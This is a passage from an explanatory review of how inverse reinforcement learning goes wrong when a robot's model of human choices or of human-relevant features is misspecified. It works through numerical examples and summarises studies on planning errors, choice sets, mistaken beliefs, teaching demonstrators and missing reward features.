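Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to state s′, and r is the reward for that step. A perfect planner repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time. A short-sighted planner stops after a few repetitions, so it ignores rewards further in the future. An optimistic planner raises the probabilities of good outcomes. Another planner distorts the rewards, replacing a gain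 of r with log(1 + r) and multiplying losses by a constant.

The distorted rewards produce the simplest error. This planner values a gain of 4 units at 1.61 and a gain of 1 unit at 0.69. A learner that assumes undistorted rewards will infer that the larger gain is worth 2.3 times as much as the smaller one, when it is worth four times as much.

A learner that doesn't account for a person's short-sightedness overvalues nearby rewards. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a simulated person on a grid walks to a reward at the bottom, although there is another at the top. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they never consider the top reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

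The size of this error depends on how much randomness the learner assumes. Suppose the near reward is three steps away and worth 1, and the far one is six steps away and worth 4. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and β = 10, which was Chan and colleagues' default. If people chose that way, they would pick the near reward less than once in a trillion times. A single walk to the near reward therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 800 billion away from the true values and towards the theory that both rewards are worth 1. With β = 1, the factor is only about 9. A learner with the right planning model would infer that the near reward is worth having and leave its estimate of the far one unchanged.

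For the main comparison, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, and 64 candidate reward functions. They scored the learner by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, averaged over many trials. A lower score is better. A learner that ignores the demonstrations and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores log 64, or 4.16.

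One learner was given the correct model of the demonstrator's irrationality, while the other always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The second did much worse, and the gap between the two was far larger than the variation in the first learner's performance across types of irrationality. The driving task described below gave the same result. In some cases the second learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. So would the Bayesian learner in the delayed prize example, where twenty choices raised its log loss from 0.69 to 4.6 because they led it to put nearly all its probability on the wrong value.

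A rough model of a person's irrationality often removes much of the harm. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a learner that modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting when the person actually stopped planning after a fixed number of steps.

### When bad planning makes inference easier

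Chan and colleagues also found that a learner with the correct model can infer more from an irrational person than from a rational one. In the random environments, this held for at least one setting of every kind of irrationality they tried except distorted rewards.

The delayed prize shows why. A perfectly rational person with a discount factor of 0.7 waits whenever the prize is worth more than 2.92. Watching this person wait, however long, tells an observer only that the prize is worth more than that. A Boltzmann-rational person waits more often the more the prize is worth, so an observer who knows β can work out its value from how often the person waits. Chan and colleagues prove a general version, in which the rational person's behaviour contains no information about the reward and the Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it exactly.

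The driving task shows the same effect. A simulated driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The learner is given the driver's planning horizon and must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. The last column converts the log loss into a typical probability.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
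| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

A learner that has seen no demonstrations also gives the true reward a probability of 25 per cent, because there are four candidates. The driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the learner gains almost nothing by watching. Drivers with shorter horizons also merge if they care little about speed, but they leave the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot.

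Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to give short-sighted demonstrations on purpose. They haven't tested this with real people, and they note that it helps only if the learner has a precise model of the demonstrator's irrationality, which a learner usually lacks.

### Options the person never had

Even a good planner can only choose from the options they know about and can carry out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A learning algorithm that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

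The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over the choice set, meaning every option the person could have chosen. If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, the formula gives its purchase a probability of 1 under every reward function, so the purchase is no evidence of what the shopper prefers. But suppose the learner's model wrongly includes both packs in the choice set, with β = 1, and the learner is deciding whether the shopper prefers the cheap pack by 2 units or the flashy one by 2 units. Each purchase then multiplies the odds in favour of the flashy pack by e², or about 7.4. After three purchases, even odds become about 400 to 1.

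Freedman and colleagues sort such mismatches into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option across both sets was available to the person, and B if it appears only in the learner's set. The number is 1 if the learner's set omits some of the person's real options, 2 if it adds options the person didn't have, and 3 if it does both. There is no class B1, because a set that only omits options can't contain one the person didn't have.

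They tested each class with 24 random pairs of choice sets, on grids where a robot crosses a field with patches of lava to reach a goal worth 2 units. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their own set. Regret is how much less the robot earned than it would have with the correct choice set, so it is negative when the mistake helped.

| Class | Learner's set | Best option | Mean regret |
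|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlapping | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | Only in the learner's set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlapping | Only in the learner's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The mean for B3 is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the largest being 24.7 units.

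Freedman and colleagues prove that the first two rows must mirror each other. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret. The average regret is therefore zero when both orders are equally likely, but the regrets don't cancel for a designer who always errs in the same direction.

In class B3, the learner can infer the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person chooses between two long paths full of lava and takes the one with slightly less lava. The set of paths the learner assumes were available lacks the person's other path but includes several shorter ones with less lava. The chosen path is the longest in this set and has the most lava, so the learner infers that the person likes lava and long trips. When the set also includes the person's other path, as in class B2, the learner correctly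 infers that the person dislikes lava but still infers that they like long trips.

A larger set doesn't always prevent the reversal, because it is guaranteed to include something worse than the demonstration only if the person had at least two options. The shopper had one.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mismatch. The person considers only paths that end at the goal, because people think of a goal as the place to stop, while the learner also considers a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The regret was 0.666, a third of the goal's value.

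### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, since this makes class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. In their example, a user teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by steering it with a joystick. The user wants to keep the cup level but can't control the arm well enough, and at best spills three quarters of the coffee.

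Suppose a user spills three quarters of a cup, and the learner starts with even odds on two theories, that the user wants to spill as little as possible or as much as possible. Spilling the full cup lowers the reward by 1 unit under the first theory and raises it by 1 unit under the second. β, the assumed strength of the user's preference for higher-reward options, is 5. If the learner's model includes the options of spilling none of the cup, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it, this demonstration shifts the odds to 12 to 1 that the user wants to spill as much as possible. If the model correctly includes only the two options the user had, spilling three quarters or everything, the same demonstration gives odds of 3.5 to 1 that the user wants to spill as little as possible.

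Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person who always picks their best option. They prove that a learner can become certain of the wrong reward if it assumes the person had more options than they did, but at worst learns nothing if it assumes fewer. In the extreme case, the learner assumes the demonstration was the only option, so every reward function explains it equally well.

The learner still needs alternatives to compare each demonstration with, and waiting for the user to show them takes too long. If the user can only tilt the cup or flip it over, and chooses with β = 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent. Jonnavittula and Losey's method instead generates clumsier versions of each demonstration by adding random deformations, leaving out joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. It assumes the user could have produced any of these versions.

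In a test of the new method, ten students each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks with a seven-jointed arm. The tasks were set up so that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted. Standard Bayesian IRL, which allows for any movement the arm can make, learned to copy the flawed demonstrations. The new method came closer to the intended reward and movement, and the students rated it higher. The study was small and used situations chosen to suit the method, but users of assistive robots do face such situations.

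In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, a set of options that was too small tended to make the learner overconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey found, in their proof and in simulations, that it makes the learner too cautious. Their proof assumes a person who never errs. If the learner allows for some randomness in the person's choices, removing an option makes the demonstration more probable under every reward function, but by different amounts, so the learner can become either more or less confident.

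Jonnavittula and Losey's advice is the better of the two for people who can't do what they want. These people don't have the best option, so a large set puts the learner in class B2, where mean regret is 0.228. A set of only the things they can do puts it in class A1, where mean regret is 0.04, though with 24 pairs in each class the difference could be due to chance. A large set is safer for people who had the best option and would have taken it. The designer of a robot arm probably has a fair idea of which kind of user to expect.

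### Mistaken beliefs about the world

People also choose badly because they are wrong about what their actions will do. If the learner doesn't account for this, it infers too high a reward when the person is too optimistic about the outcome and too low a reward when they are too pessimistic. In the café example from the previous section, the walk is worth nothing to the person, the drink is worth 4, and they go on 73.1 per cent of days if they think the café is always open. If the café is in fact shut half the time, and the learner's model of the café is correct but the person's isn't, the learner infers that the drink is worth 8, because the person goes just as often for a drink they get only half the time. If the café is always open but the person thinks it is shut half the time, they go on half the days, and the learner infers that the drink is worth 2.

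Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, show that the inferred reward can even change sign. They simulated a person who watches a robot move around a seven-by-seven grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The person rates each movement by how well it matches what they expected, but wrongly believes that the robot's "up" and "down" commands are swapped. When the robot moves towards the reward, the person thinks it has given the wrong command.

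Two methods that assumed the simulated person had correct beliefs inferred roughly the reverse of the true reward. The method that learned from the ratings was off by 26.7 units, summing the differences across the grid. Maximum-entropy IRL, which learned from demonstrations of the person's own policy, was off by 23.3. Gong and Zhang's method, which infers the reward and the person's beliefs together, was off by 12.2. Reddy, Dragan and Levine studied a related problem in 2018 with a method that, according to Gong and Zhang, learns what people believe about the dynamics when the reward is already known.

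In a second experiment, people recruited online rated a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can carry an umbrella, which keeps it dry but may make it spill. Half the participants saw a humanoid robot and half saw a wheeled one, and quality checks left twelve people in each group. Gong and Zhang had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but the people who saw it expected more spills, rating the likelihood 3.58 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also said they cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67, compared with 2.83).

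The method that allowed for mistaken beliefs recovered this difference in preferences from the ratings, while the method that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite. The groups were small, and the only check on people's true preferences was what they had said a few minutes earlier. Still, the study shows that a robot's appearance alone can give people wrong beliefs about its abilities.

### Things the person did not notice

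A person may know that ice is slippery and still not notice the ice ahead. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who attends to only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others weren't there. The driver tends to choose a set of objects that leads to a good plan, but attending to each object takes a little mental effort, and personal biases, such as a habit of overlooking ice, also affect the choice.

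They tested whether ordinary IRL could reproduce such a driver's behaviour. On their simulated road, the reward is 100 for reaching the destination, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car. A car on ice slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. The IRL learner had to find the reward that best explained 100 recorded drives by somebody who tends to overlook ice. It started with the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice. It could also adjust the discount factor, the temperature and the share of random actions.

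The best fit matched the real driver's behavior poorly. The real driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver also behaved more erratically and sometimes never arrived. A bonus gives the fitted driver a reason to cross the ice, but the fitted driver still accounts for the danger of slipping into a cone, which the real driver never considered.

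This differs from the delayed prize example, where the wrong model fitted the choices perfectly. The failure here arises partly because the reward function was so restricted. A reward function with a separate number for every action in every state could have fitted the choices more closely but, as the first section explained, it would not have shown what the driver wanted.

Banerjee and colleagues then inferred the attention biases from the driving. With 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 drives from each, their method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that most drivers pay attention to the relevant ones whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about it. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real roads, with 12 minutes of driving from each. In all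 these tests the reward was known, and no human driver took part. The researchers leave for later work the harder question of whether a learner can infer both the reward and the attention biases from the same drives.

### Demonstrating in order to teach

People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose demonstrations that make the lesson clear, rather than just pursuing their own goals. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn from watching a person's walk, just once, whether it may cross the grass. A literal person only pursues the goal, so if the grass is allowed they are equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A person who is teaching takes the grass whenever it is allowed, to show the robot that it is. Both keep to the pavement if the grass is forbidden.

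What the robot learns from a walk on the pavement therefore depends on the kind of person it assumes. If it began with even odds and assumes a literal person, it now thinks there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. If it assumes a teacher, it is certain that the grass is forbidden. The table shows the average log loss for each combination.

| The person is | The robot assumes the person is | Log loss |
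|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Teaching | Infinite |

The value in the last row is infinite because a literal person who is allowed to walk on the grass still takes the pavement half the time, and the robot then wrongly rules out that the grass is permitted. Treating a teacher as a literal person only makes the robot less sure than it could be.

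Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. A robot that correctly assumes a teacher does at least as well with a teacher as a literal robot does, because it responds to that person in the best possible way.
2. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher has adjusted their behaviour to help exactly this robot.
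3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as one that assumes a teacher, because the literal robot is the one with the right model.

A literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a teacher-assuming robot with a literal person, provided two conditions hold. The person needn't be a perfect teacher, but their attempts to teach must not make the literal robot do worse. The robot must also respond as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes.

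Milli and Dragan tested whether this holds for real people, using data that other researchers had collected online from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people just earned points for themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would get a bonus for the learner's points. This second group tended to visit several safe colours or loop over safe tiles.

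As the proof predicts, mistaking literal people for teachers did more harm than mistaking teachers for literal people. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that assumed a teacher, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people don't all teach in the same way. The teaching model fit only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed a teacher fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the robot that assumed a teacher would still have been ahead at 90 per cent. Milli and Dragan conclude that real people must also depart from the teaching model in other, unidentified ways.

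Giving the robot a model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily help it infer their rewards. Milli and Dragan tried a half-and-half mixture of the two models, which predicted the people trying to teach the robot much better than either model did alone, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They then constructed an example with two possible rewards, three possible behaviours and nine observations. One model gives the nine observed behaviours four times the probability that the other does. Yet when the robot uses each model to infer rewards from behaviour, the better predictor gives the nine true rewards a joint probability of 12.5 per cent and the worse one gives them 14.8 per cent. (The paper's formula for the second figure has one factor of 2/3 too many.) To infer a reward, a model has to be right about how behaviour would change if the reward were different, and a model can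 get better at predicting behaviour without getting better at this.

### People who are still learning

All the behavioural models so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. Somebody who has just started watching films may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. A learner that treats the early choices as settled preferences will overrate the genres the person tried and dropped.

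In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can infer in this situation under two assumptions about the person. The weaker assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward they lose per choice by not always taking the best action approaches zero as they make more choices.

Under this assumption, the learner can find out what the person likes best simply by guessing that the best action is whatever the person did last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, a learner that acts on these guesses loses at most 1 more unit of reward in total than the person did. With several states, the learner remembers the person's last action in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

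Somebody who watches a thriller every night from the start has no regret if they love thrillers and dislike everything else, but they also have none if they like all films equally, so knowing that they have no regret doesn't let a learner tell which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no method can guarantee its average error about the reward values goes to zero. This error is tolerable if the learner only has to pick tonight's film, but not if it has to choose when no thrillers are available.

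The stronger assumption is that the person is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth. More exactly, the sum of the person's misjudgements over T choices must grow no faster than T raised to some exponent below 1. For example, if the sum is at most √T, the average misjudgement is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

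For this case they prove a bound on the error in the reward values themselves. The learner counts how often the person has taken each action and finds the reward for which a Boltzmann-rational person would act with those frequencies. It needs the value of β and has to fix the sum of the rewards by convention. If the person's total misjudgement grows as √T, the learner's total error grows no faster than √(T log T), so its average error shrinks almost as fast as the person's. The bound is weak if the person takes some action very rarely, because it divides by the smallest action probability.

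The learner in the guarantee uses ordinary maximum likelihood with a fixed Boltzmann model, so it wrongly assumes that the person isn't learning. The harm from this fades as later choices outnumber the early mistakes, whereas the harm from a wrong discount factor does not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a learner could also match the person's ideal choice probabilities at a similar rate. The guarantee also requires the person to end up with the right estimate. If someone who would have loved a genre gives up on it for good after two bad films, the learner will infer that they don't like it.

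## Wrong assumptions about what people care about

A learner can have the right model of how people choose and still look for the reward in the wrong place. Most IRL algorithms search only a fixed family of reward functions, often weighted sums of listed features. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a laptop. If φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on are the values of the features in state s, the reward is

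R(s) = θ₁·φ₁(s) + θ₂·φ₂(s) + …

and the learner only has to find the weights θ. With a short list it can do this from a few demonstrations, which is why the approach remains common. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which deals with features that a person's teaching leaves unclear, still starts from a given list of candidates. But somebody has to write the list, and if they leave out something the person cares about, no set of weights may match the person's reward.

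### A missing feature

Suppose a person teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. Each demonstration is a choice between a short route and a detour, whose extra length reduces the person's reward by 1 unit. Half the time the short route passes over a laptop, and half the time it passes close to the person. The person doesn't mind coffee passing over the laptop, but coffee passing close to them reduces their reward by 3 units. With β = 1, they take the detour σ(3 − 1) = 88 per cent of the time when the short route comes close to them, and σ(−1) = 27 per cent of the time when it doesn't.

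The learner's list includes the extra length and the laptop but not the person. The table shows the costs it learns from unlimited data. These costs depend on how often the short route passes either both the laptop and the person or neither.

| Laptop and person go together | Inferred cost of the extra length | Inferred cost of passing the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 90% of the time | 0.71 | 2.22 |
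| 50% of the time (unrelated) | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| True values | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When the laptop and the missing feature always occur together, the learner assigns the feature's full weight to the laptop and predicts the person's choices perfectly. When they are unrelated, the learner assigns none of that weight to the laptop and instead accounts for the detours by inferring that the person slightly enjoys a longer route.

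Now somebody puts the laptop away while the person stays beside the short route. With the costs from either of the top two rows, the robot takes the short route and carries the coffee right past the person, which costs them 3 units instead of 1. With the costs from the third row, it takes the detour, but it would do so even if nobody were there.

Adding the person to the list would help unless the laptop and the person always appear together. In that case, any two penalties that add up to 3 would fit equally well, so the learner's problem would be ambiguity instead of misspecification.

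### Inferring β as a warning sign

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way for a robot to detect that its list is inadequate. The robot infers β together with the weights, whereas designers usually fix β in advance. The inferred β serves as a measure of how well the robot's family of rewards explains the person's behaviour. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the weights, so the size of β would be meaningless if the weight vector could have any length. The method therefore fixes that length at 1.

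For any candidate reward function, the best-fitting β is the value that makes the paths the model predicts earn the same reward, on average, as the path the person took. Suppose there are five possible paths, with rewards of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 under some candidate. If the person takes the path with reward 4, the fit keeps improving as β rises. If they take the one with reward 3, the best β is 0.57. If they take the one with reward 2, which is the average of all five, the best β is 0, as if they had chosen at random.

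A person who cares about an unlisted feature will often take a path that looks mediocre under every candidate reward, so the best-fitting β is low for all of them. The robot can treat this as a sign that its list is missing a feature, and either stop to ask or ignore the behavior it can't explain.

The researchers tested this on a robot arm with seven joints. The robot's list of features contained efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The researchers used 19 combinations of weights for these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They updated the probability of each of the 171 pairs with Bayes' rule, and approximated the sum in the Boltzmann formula with 1,500 computer-generated paths.

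Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to the table. When they had to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations individually gave a high β for the correct weights. The most likely β for all twelve together was about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best demonstrations, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the correct weights. When people had to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not on the list, the robot inferred a low β for every candidate, and combining the twelve demonstrations made this clearer.

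### Learning less from unexplained corrections

A person can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on the person's effort. If the only listed feature is height above the table, and only the downward part of a push affects it, the bracket equals the square of the sideways part. A push straight down gives a very high β̂, and doubling the sideways part divides β̂ by four.

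The robot then updates its weights by

new θ = old θ − α·p·(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)),

where Φ adds up each feature along a path, α sets the size of the step, and p is the probability that the push was about a listed feature. The standard method assumes that p is always 1. The researchers calibrated p with single pushes from twelve other people, whose intentions they knew because they had assigned them. Pushes about unlisted features gave lower values of β̂ on average, but they still changed the listed features noticeably. A person who pushes the arm to keep a cup upright may also lower it, and the standard method then wrongly learns something about height.

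In the main study, twelve participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the relevant feature was missing from the list, the new method came significantly closer to the desired path than the standard one, and its weights shifted less. When the feature was on the list, the two methods did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot had completed the task or understood them didn't differ significantly. This is roughly as expected, since ignoring a correction protects what the robot has already learned but doesn't teach it what the person wants.

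### When β misleads

A low β can also come from a clumsy demonstrator. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a feature on the robot's list. This feature summed the distance to the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt. The results from single demonstrations were often unclear, but all twelve together pointed to the correct weights with a fairly high β.

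The opposite failure is harder to detect. The researchers again asked people to keep the cup away from their body, but from a different starting position. Some of the demonstrated paths also avoided the laptop, and one of these gave a high β for a reward based only on the laptop. Paths that ignored the laptop gave a low β. With all twelve paths combined, the robot remained uncertain but still favoured the laptop reward. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020), a short summary of this work, reports that β was always low when the list could not explain the demonstrations, but this case is an exception.

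The coffee example shows how weak the warning can be. With the weights scaled to length 1, β is 3.16 when the list of features is correct. When the person is missing from the list, β is 3.16 if the laptop and the person always appear together, 2.33 if they appear together 90 per cent of the time and 0.30 if they are unrelated. At 90 per cent, β is only about a quarter lower, even though nearly all of the inferred concern for the laptop should have gone to the person. Somebody who really avoided laptops but chose a little more randomly would produce the same value.

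Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell from β whether it is missing a feature or has a wrong model of how the person behaves. A person who plans badly or has fewer options than the robot assumes may also seem to choose at random.

A single β also assumes that people attend equally well to everything they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each listed feature its own β. If a person's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, they may not care about it, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, because a β of zero and a weight of zero have the same effect. So it names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

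In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such a request raised the robot's score by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The effect is small, and the request always named the right feature, so the study tested whether asking helps but not whether the robot can work out what to ask. The method also works only if the neglected feature is already on the list.

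### Goals beyond the recording

The missing feature may be a goal that the person reaches only after the recording ends. Steinhardt and Evans point out that people do many things to reach a distant goal, such as studying every night for an exam. If the learner observes only the studying, and its possible rewards don't include the exam, it will infer that the person enjoys studying. As with the laptop, it assigns the weight of the missing feature to a visible one.

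The data that companies collect make this mistake likely. Short snapshots of many people are much easier to get than a long record of one person. But snapshots don't show whether two people who act differently have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. Some online services follow individuals for years, but they miss most of what happens offline. A service might record a student reading course notes and Wikipedia on most days but not the final exam or the internship that followed.

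A full record may not be enough either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. If it gives boring work a probability of 99 per cent every day, a model that includes the goal must give the person's actual behaviour an average probability of at least 94.6 per cent (a geometric mean) to fit the data better. If the second model is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, it can fall below that, and maximum likelihood will favour the false model. If the recording stops on day 99, it contains no evidence against the false model. The error appears when a short cut to the goal becomes available and the false model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work.

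A learner who understands a student's goal may not be better at predicting details, such as which chapters the student reads. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to expect better predictions, but they are not reassured. They note that language models that treated sentences as simple sequences of words had predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguists believed that the trees described language more accurately. This is only an analogy, but it shows that a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better.

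### Longer lists need more data

Designers could avoid many of these errors by listing more features, but each added feature gives the learner another weight to estimate. In the coffee example, suppose the laptop and the person go together 90 per cent of the time. By the large-sample formula, a learner that includes the person as a feature needs 3.3 times as many choices as one that omits it to estimate the penalty for passing the laptop with the same standard error.

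After ten choices, the two learners do about equally badly on this cost, with a mean squared error of 7.2 for the short list and 7.4 for the longer one. After a hundred choices, the error is 5.2 with the short list and 0.7 with the longer one. The figures for ten choices are rough because in about a third of such samples the laptop and the person go together every time, so the learner with the longer list can't separate them.

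Deep IRL goes much further than adding a feature or two. It uses a neural network to learn a reward directly from the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it. The network can represent far more rewards, but it needs more demonstrations and may generalise poorly to situations unlike them. A wider range of possible rewards also makes β less useful as a warning, because one of them will probably fit whatever the person does. Bobu and colleagues expect that only a large and varied set of demonstrations could then reveal the problem.

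### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot can instead start with a short list of features and add to it when β is low. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) describes a method in which the robot then asks the person for feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.

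The feature's value should fall along each trace, so every pair of states in a trace gives the robot a comparison. The method also treats all the starting points as equal in value to one another, and does the same for the end points. Ten traces of 21 states each yield 2,190 comparisons, and a small neural network learns the feature from them. The robot adds the feature to the list with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the correction it could not explain before.

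In experiments with a real robot arm and a user study in simulation, this method learned rewards that generalised better than those from deep IRL, and it needed much less human input. It was still susceptible to accidental correlations. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train the network on positions and orientations together, so they reported results with only one or the other.

A trace can also leave it unclear which object matters. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion, and the person shifts the laptop until that motion is acceptable, so only the laptop's position can explain the change.

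The researchers tested this with a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid. When trained on traces of the arm's movements, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered. When trained on edits to the scene, one model came close to the true feature, two others penalized too wide an area, and the earlier method failed. The model that came close relied on hand-built descriptions of each object's position relative to the robot's hand. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet tested how other people would use the method.

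People can also tell the robot what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to turn a typed correction into changes to the list of features. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that no longer seems relevant. The robot then learns the weight of each feature from demonstrations.

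The researchers compared FLEX with an earlier method that can only add features. They scored the paths each method produced from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. In seven small navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The earlier method scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. In longer sequences of simulated corrections, the earlier method got worse as it accumulated irrelevant features. Twelve participants also rated FLEX higher for understanding what they meant.

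The tests used preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and a lit candle away from paper. The researchers say the language model's common sense handles these easily but fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A designer is also most likely to have left those preferences off the list.

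## How much damage a small error in the assumed behaviour can do

Most of the errors in assumed behaviour described so far were large. The learner in the delayed prize example used a discount factor of 0.9 for a person whose real one was 0.7, and Gong and Zhang's simulated person had two of the robot's commands swapped. Researchers can correct such errors once they know about them, but no behavioural model will ever describe people exactly, so it matters how wrong the learned reward can be when the model is nearly correct.

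Two groups have studied mathematically how much damage a small error can do, and they reached different conclusions. Hong and colleagues expect better models of people to lead to steadily better estimates of reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, 2024). Both groups prove their claims, which differ because the groups make different assumptions and measure error differently.

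### A close model and a very wrong reward

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the policy the model predicts. In the strictest version of this measure, they take the largest divergence over every state and every reward the person might have, so a model with a small error has to be nearly right everywhere.

When actions are continuous, as when a driver chooses how hard to press a pedal, even a very small divergence between the behavioural model and the person's actual behaviour does not guarantee an accurate reward estimate. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, there is a possible person who stays within that limit and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is far from the learner's estimate. The gap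 is at least half the width of the range of rewards under consideration.

They illustrate this with a single action. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ).

If θ is near 1, high numbers earn more, and if θ is near 0, low numbers do. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, sees the person pick 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. (Hong and colleagues use a choice of exactly 1, but there the formula gives a reward of zero for every θ below 1.)

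The real person follows the same model unless their θ is below 0.001. In that case, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is a trillionth wide, such a person picks a number from it about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence is only 0.012. Anyone who knew about this quirk would infer from a choice of 0.99 that θ is below 0.001, so the learner's estimate is wrong by almost the full range.

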